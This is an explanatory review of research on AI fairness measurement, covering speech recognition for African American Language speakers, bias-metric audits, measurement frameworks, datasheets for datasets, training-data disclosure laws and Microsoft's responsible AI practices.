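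Participants described a lot of work that error rates don't measure. One, who interviewed Black patients for research, had to correct the automatic transcripts by hand. Another let a daughter talk to the Google Home. Several changed the way they spoke, and one said, "you have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding". Some gave up and typed instead. Participants also objected to writing tools. One asked why Grammarly treated AAL as a typing error, and another loved automatic correction for emails but had turned it off for text messages.

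The participants often blamed the failures on a lack of Black speakers in the training data and among the designers. They could describe the failures well but did not necessarily know the technical cause. The researchers also recruited some of them through message boards inside a large technology company, so the group may have known more about technology than most AAL speakers do. Nineteen interviews can't show how common each experience is, but Cunningham and colleagues draw on them to propose measuring how often users correct a system, type instead of speaking, or change the way they talk. This is probably the clearest case in the joint work of the third recommendation leading to a possible measurement. The 2020 survey had left out speech, but Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues have since reviewed how speech recognition researchers conceive of bias and fairness in *Toward Responsible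 ASR for African American English Speakers*.

Language models can also write AAL, which raises the question of when users want them to. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, a University of Maryland paper with Daumé as last author, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about this. Respondents mostly wanted the system to use mainstream American English or to let them choose. They preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to a system that adapts automatically in text messages. A designer who made a chatbot answer every Black user in AAL would therefore be ignoring what most respondents asked for.

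In the second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged continuations of interviews and tweets without knowing which were written by people and which by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The scores ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. For the interviews, annotators found more features of AAL in GPT's text (1.18) than in the human original (0.18), which may mean that the model was exaggerating the dialect. They mostly disagreed that the models were mocking Black speech. Llama's tweets were the exception, averaging 0.14 compared with −0.79 for the human tweets.

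Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAL was about as authentic as human speech and, on average, not mocking or offensive. The first claim is somewhat too strong, because they often infer equality from the lack of a statistically significant difference, which can also mean that the sample was too small to detect one. The human tweets were also a poor standard, since annotators tended to disagree that they contained AAL. The researchers acknowledge that a good average can hide bad cases, and they show outputs that individual annotators found strongly mocking or offensive. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a weak guide to current systems, but the preference for having a choice depends less on how well a particular model writes.

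### Whether the field changed

Researchers have often cited the 2020 survey, but later audits found the same faults. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 tests of bias in language models from 77 papers. In 11% of the tests it was unclear what bias the researchers meant, and in 22% it was unclear how a good model should behave. The authors call the lack of clarity about bias "disappointing", given the 2020 survey's prominence.

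One test has a model fill in the country in a sentence saying that people from there are pirates. A model counts as biased if it is more likely to choose some countries than others, such as Somalia over Austria. But Austria has no coast, so a model could choose Somalia partly because it has learned some geography. The score is meaningful only once the researcher has decided whether an unbiased model should ignore such facts or use them without exaggerating.

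The audit also found that 68% of the tests examined only general-purpose models, before anyone had built them into an application. Several people coded a tenth of the papers from the ACL Anthology and rarely disagreed, but only one person coded each of the rest. The 2020 survey gives less evidence that its coding was reliable. *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a different set of 146 papers to see whether anyone could act on the results of their bias measures, and found that researchers often left out information needed to do so.

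Blodgett co-wrote both audits, so they are not independent checks on her earlier work. The figures of 16% of papers with vague or missing motives in 2020 and 11% of tests with unclear bias in 2023 do not show a trend, because the two audits counted different things in different kinds of research. The audits do show that the problem continued after the survey.

### Evaluation as social-science measurement

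The same confusion affects tests that have nothing to do with bias. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) distinguish between disagreeing about what a task is and disagreeing about how to measure success at it. Two researchers may both want a program to summarize news, but only one may expect it to use outside knowledge. Even if they agree on the task, they may disagree about whether a benchmark, a standard test with known answers, measures success at it properly.

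They asked 46 practitioners about eight tasks. For sentiment analysis, ratings of how clearly and consistently the field defines the task ran from 2 to 6 on a six-point scale. Machine translation seemed better defined, but respondents had a low opinion of its metrics, which suggests that a clearly defined task can still be poorly measured. The survey recorded impressions of how clear the definitions were and didn't compare the definitions themselves, and 32 of the 46 respondents were academic researchers. Still, it casts doubt on one of the examples from 2020, because a gap in sentiment scores is hard to interpret, as racial bias or as anything else, if researchers don't agree on what sentiment is.

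Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a general procedure in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Barocas, Blodgett and Wortman Vaughan are coauthors, but Daumé is not. The paper adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring contested ideas such as democracy. The framework separates the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments used to measure it and the resulting measurements.

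Suppose a team wants to know how much demeaning text a chatbot produces. The team first chooses which groups to consider, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then defines "demeaning" through recognizable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. It writes instructions for annotators or trains a classifier only after making these choices. Finally, the annotators or the classifier label a sample of outputs, and the team counts the occurrences.

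The early steps need no programming, so people outside the team can object before the definition is turned into code. Disabled people might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational", an example the authors take from their own work in industry. People could also challenge the simple sum, since it counts every occurrence equally even if one insult is much worse than another.

Wallach and colleagues then list seven ways to check whether a measurement is valid. One is to see whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, a check that bias metrics often fail. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (2025), Felkner, Lim and May found very low correlation between two common approaches. The metrics in *Why Don’t Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) did agree closely, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.98, after the researchers used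 other language models to vary the prompts. But metrics can agree with one another and all miss the harm, so the other checks matter too. One of them considers the effects of measuring. For example, a company that uses its measurements to suppress demeaning text may also silence people who want help writing about insults they have suffered.

Wallach and colleagues accept that their procedure takes a lot of work, but argue that any serious change to evaluation would. Harvey and colleagues found practitioners who lacked the time to adapt existing tests, and such practitioners may well lack the time for this procedure too. Wallach and colleagues offer no experiment showing that teams that follow it produce better evaluations than teams that don't, and they accept that better measurements won't necessarily lead to better systems.

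In July 2025, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari reported in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that researchers still often skip defining unfairness. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) includes a sample card on which developers would list what they tested. The sample covers stereotypes and unequal refusals for women and men who are Muslim or Christian, and gives the exact prompts. It also lists downstream allocational harms as excluded, so readers would know that nobody had tested for them.

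## Datasheets for datasets and the effect on company practice

When a test shows that a system fails one group of people, the cause may be the data it learned from. A team will struggle to trace the fault if nobody recorded where the data came from or whom they describe. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers set questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, uses and upkeep. Daumé and his six co-authors circulated a draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021.

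### How a datasheet works

The idea comes from electronics, where a capacitor comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because real capacitors differ slightly from the ideal, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit can cause trouble in another. Similarly, a collection of photographs may suit one program and be wrong for another.

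The analogy between datasets and electronic components is limited. International standards specify how to test components, whereas machine learning had no standard way even to describe a dataset. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so readers have to trust its author.

"Datasheets for Datasets" addresses two audiences. People who use a dataset need to know whether it suits their task, and people who make one should think about its risks. The paper recommends that makers read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. It opposes automating datasheets for this reason. A program could perhaps give users the facts they need, but the makers would no longer have to think about them.

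The questions follow the life of a dataset. The table gives one from each group, in simplified wording.

| Group | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did the makers create the dataset? |
| Composition | Is it a sample from a larger set and, if so, is it representative? |
| Collection | Did the people in the data consent to its collection and use? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data as well? |
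| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
| Distribution | What licence or terms of use will apply? |
| Maintenance | Will the makers correct errors, and how will users hear about it? |

The authors refined the questions over about a year. They first wrote datasheets for two well-known datasets, which exposed gaps and repetition in the questions. Product teams at two large American technology companies then tried the questions, in some cases with the authors' help, and dozens of researchers, practitioners and civil servants commented on the draft.

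The product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Daumé and his coauthors deleted it and spread its questions over the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead, so that engineers wouldn't have to make legal judgements. These changes probably made the questions easier to answer, though "Datasheets for Datasets" gives no figures for how teams responded before and after.

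### A datasheet for film reviews

One of the two trial datasets was a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University first released in 2002. Researchers use it to train and test programs for sentiment analysis. A later version contains 2,000 reviews from an internet newsgroup, each labeled positive or negative.

Pang and Lee labeled the reviews using the reviewers' star ratings. On a five-star scale, they counted four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, three or more was positive and one or fewer was negative. They discarded everything in between. A user can see from these rules that a three-star review was positive on the four-star scale but discarded on the five-star scale. The user also learns that the dataset has no lukewarm reviews, so a program that does well on it may still do badly on ordinary reviews, many of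 which are mixed.

Other answers concern the reviewers. Pang and Lee took at most 20 positive and 20 negative reviews from each author, so a few prolific critics could not dominate. Nobody tested whether the sample was representative. The reviewers presumably knew that their posts were public, but nobody told them about the dataset or asked for their consent. The processed reviews leave out names and email addresses, but the original postings include them, so using the originals raises a privacy problem.

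Gebru and colleagues warn under "Uses" that a system trained only on film reviews may not work on other text. They advise against using such a system to make consequential decisions about people without further checks. A company that wanted to score job applicants' letters for enthusiasm would have good reason to look for other data.

Several answers are "Unknown", including who collected the reviews and over what period. Gebru and colleagues had to rely on what Pang and Lee had published, and chose the two datasets largely for their exemplary documentation. Datasheets for most other datasets would presumably have more blanks, which is a good reason to answer the questions while the dataset is being created.

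The other trial dataset, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, consists of photographs from news articles. Most of the people in it are white men and very few are under 20, so it would be a poor test of a face recognition system for a school.

### Uptake and objections

A datasheet describes data, while a *model card* describes a trained model, including how well it performs and what it is for. If two companies trained different models on Pang and Lee's reviews, each model would need its own model card, but the datasheet would be the same. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as a follow-up to datasheets, in a paper Gebru co-wrote.

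By January 2020, according to Gebru and colleagues, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun piloting datasheets within product teams. Google had released a shorter "data card" with a large image dataset, and IBM researchers had proposed "factsheets" for AI services. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other groups, was working on common guidance. This account comes from Gebru and colleagues themselves, who don't report how many teams took part or whether the teams continued, and it covers only very large companies. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, part of the Partnership's project, warned that most corporate views on documentation came from such companies and that engineers with fewer resources might need something different.

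Researchers readily adopted datasheets. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) calls them the general baseline for describing datasets. Others have made versions for art and health data, and *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) adds one for speech.

Everyday practice lagged behind. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organizations, who named documentation as one of their biggest challenges. According to the interviews, the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) notes that model cards are the default document on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Yet one large analysis found them for only 44.2% of the models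 there.

There is some evidence that datasheets help people who read them. *Right the docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Boyd that found, according to its title, that datasheets "help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data". It also cites a 2022 study by Heger and others on what practitioners think of data documentation and need from it. An engineer who notices a problem still needs the time and authority to fix it, which many of Holstein's interviewees lacked.

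Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes time to create, that companies will have to change how they work, and that the answers may reveal trade secrets or create legal risks. But they expect dataset makers to spend less time answering one-off questions and to be able to show that they take transparency seriously. They believe the benefits "significantly outweigh the costs" but don't estimate either. They also expect companies to adapt the questions to their own tools, even if that sometimes means recording less.

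Others have tried to reduce the work of documenting datasets. Wortman Vaughan co-wrote *Open Datasheets*, a 2023 proposal for documentation that software can read, listed in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024). *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* has language models extract the information, although Gebru and colleagues had advised against automation. Automation seems harmless for an old dataset, since its makers have no decisions left to reconsider. For a new one, it would defeat half the purpose of a datasheet, which is to make the makers reconsider their decisions.

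Scale is a harder problem. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) notes that datasets are often "far too large to check all the data manually", and the text used to train a large language model is an extreme case. Gebru and colleagues conceded that people who scrape data from websites usually can't ask for consent or find out who wrote what. They suggested using aggregate demographic information where it exists, and adapting the questions for data that change constantly. This helps with a company's emails, since someone may have figures on its employees, but it doesn't help much with a dataset drawn from a large part of the web.

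### Disclosure required by law

Datasheets were voluntary, so a company with something to hide could choose not to write one. Since then, California and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early results vague. OpenAI, for example, lists broad types of source, such as public websites and licensed datasets, but does not tell copyright holders whether their work is included. The AI company xAI challenged the law as a threat to its trade secrets and free speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

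The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose" models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template covers the provider and the model, the sources of data (public, private, crawled from the web, taken from users or computer-generated), and how the provider respected copyright limits and removed illegal content.

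The Commission's template overlaps with a datasheet's questions on composition, collection and preprocessing. But its main purpose is to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, whereas a datasheet also helps developers choose suitable data. The resemblance doesn't show that the Commission took the idea from Gebru and colleagues.

The EU duty to publish a summary of training content applied to new models from August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. In March, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training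 Data Transparency* still reported none from the leading developers.

Enforcement seems to have increased the number of published summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group that Blankvoort and Pandit belong to, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and lists 46 models without one. The group grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). The table shows some of its grades.

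| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades depend on the group's own choices, including how much each answer counts and its decision to treat optional answers as compulsory. The Phi-4 grade may also be unfair, because nothing in the document identifies it as an EU summary. Microsoft published other data summaries for California's law and may have written this one for the same purpose.

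The group's specific complaints are more persuasive than its letter grades. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. None lists the websites it crawled itself, although the template asks for them. The group accuses most providers of box-ticking. Gebru and colleagues had tried to prevent this by writing questions that couldn't be answered with just "yes" or "no", but no wording can stop a company from answering vaguely. The size of the web makes it impossible to describe every page by hand, but it doesn't excuse these gaps, because a company should know which version of an archive it downloaded.

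Orr objects that even a full list of contents would leave out why a company chose its data, and that documentation written afterwards makes a messy process look neat. Datasheets partly meet this objection because they include questions about purpose and makers are encouraged to start them early, but a datasheet written at the end could still make the process look neater than it was.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early to know whether the requests will improve the summaries.

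### Microsoft's own rules

Microsoft is the company the joint papers are most likely to have changed, since most of the datasheet authors worked there when they began. In 2020, Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Daumé was not an author, but two of his regular co-authors were. A checklist reminds a team what to do, whereas a datasheet records information, and Gebru and colleagues insisted that their questions were not a checklist. Designing the checklist with the people who would use it was a sensible response to the earlier interviews.

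Microsoft's internal rules for building AI, the Responsible AI Standard, date from 2019. The company updated them in 2022 and rewrote them in 2025–26, with separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying it. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, including some from responsible AI research. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (1 September 2026) says that the 2022 update reflected "ongoing research" but doesn't say whose.

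Parts of Microsoft's process resemble ideas in the joint papers. For example, the company gives extra scrutiny to systems that could significantly affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, which is close to the idea of allocational harm. But lawyers and regulators worried about unfair hiring and lending long before anyone used that term, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the papers influenced Microsoft.

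Microsoft has new templates for data summaries and model cards, and has published 20 cards for applications and platforms since January 2026. It attributes these templates to lessons learned and to regulation, naming California's law and the EU's code of practice. In explaining them, it cites none of Daumé's joint papers with the FATE group. The company's recent data summaries get about the same grades as its competitors', so having the inventors of datasheets on its staff has not made it unusually open about its data.

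The clearest influence is on how Microsoft tests its systems. The company says its approach to developing automated evaluations is "grounded in" the social-science measurement framework of its Sociotechnical Alignment Center, the FATE group's partner. It cites the 2025 position paper by Wallach and others and the study by Harvey and colleagues of practitioners who measure representational harms. In 2026 it also released ASSERT, a free tool that builds on the framework and turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests. Wallach and Blodgett co-wrote both papers without Daumé, so his contribution was indirect. It came mainly through the 2020 survey, which had already recommended that researchers define a harm before measuring it.

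Microsoft also uses software to automate part of defining a risk, with policy and subject experts involved. Wallach and colleagues wanted people outside the team to be able to challenge these definitions, but Microsoft doesn't mention outsiders in its description of the software. The company reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many products changed as a result.
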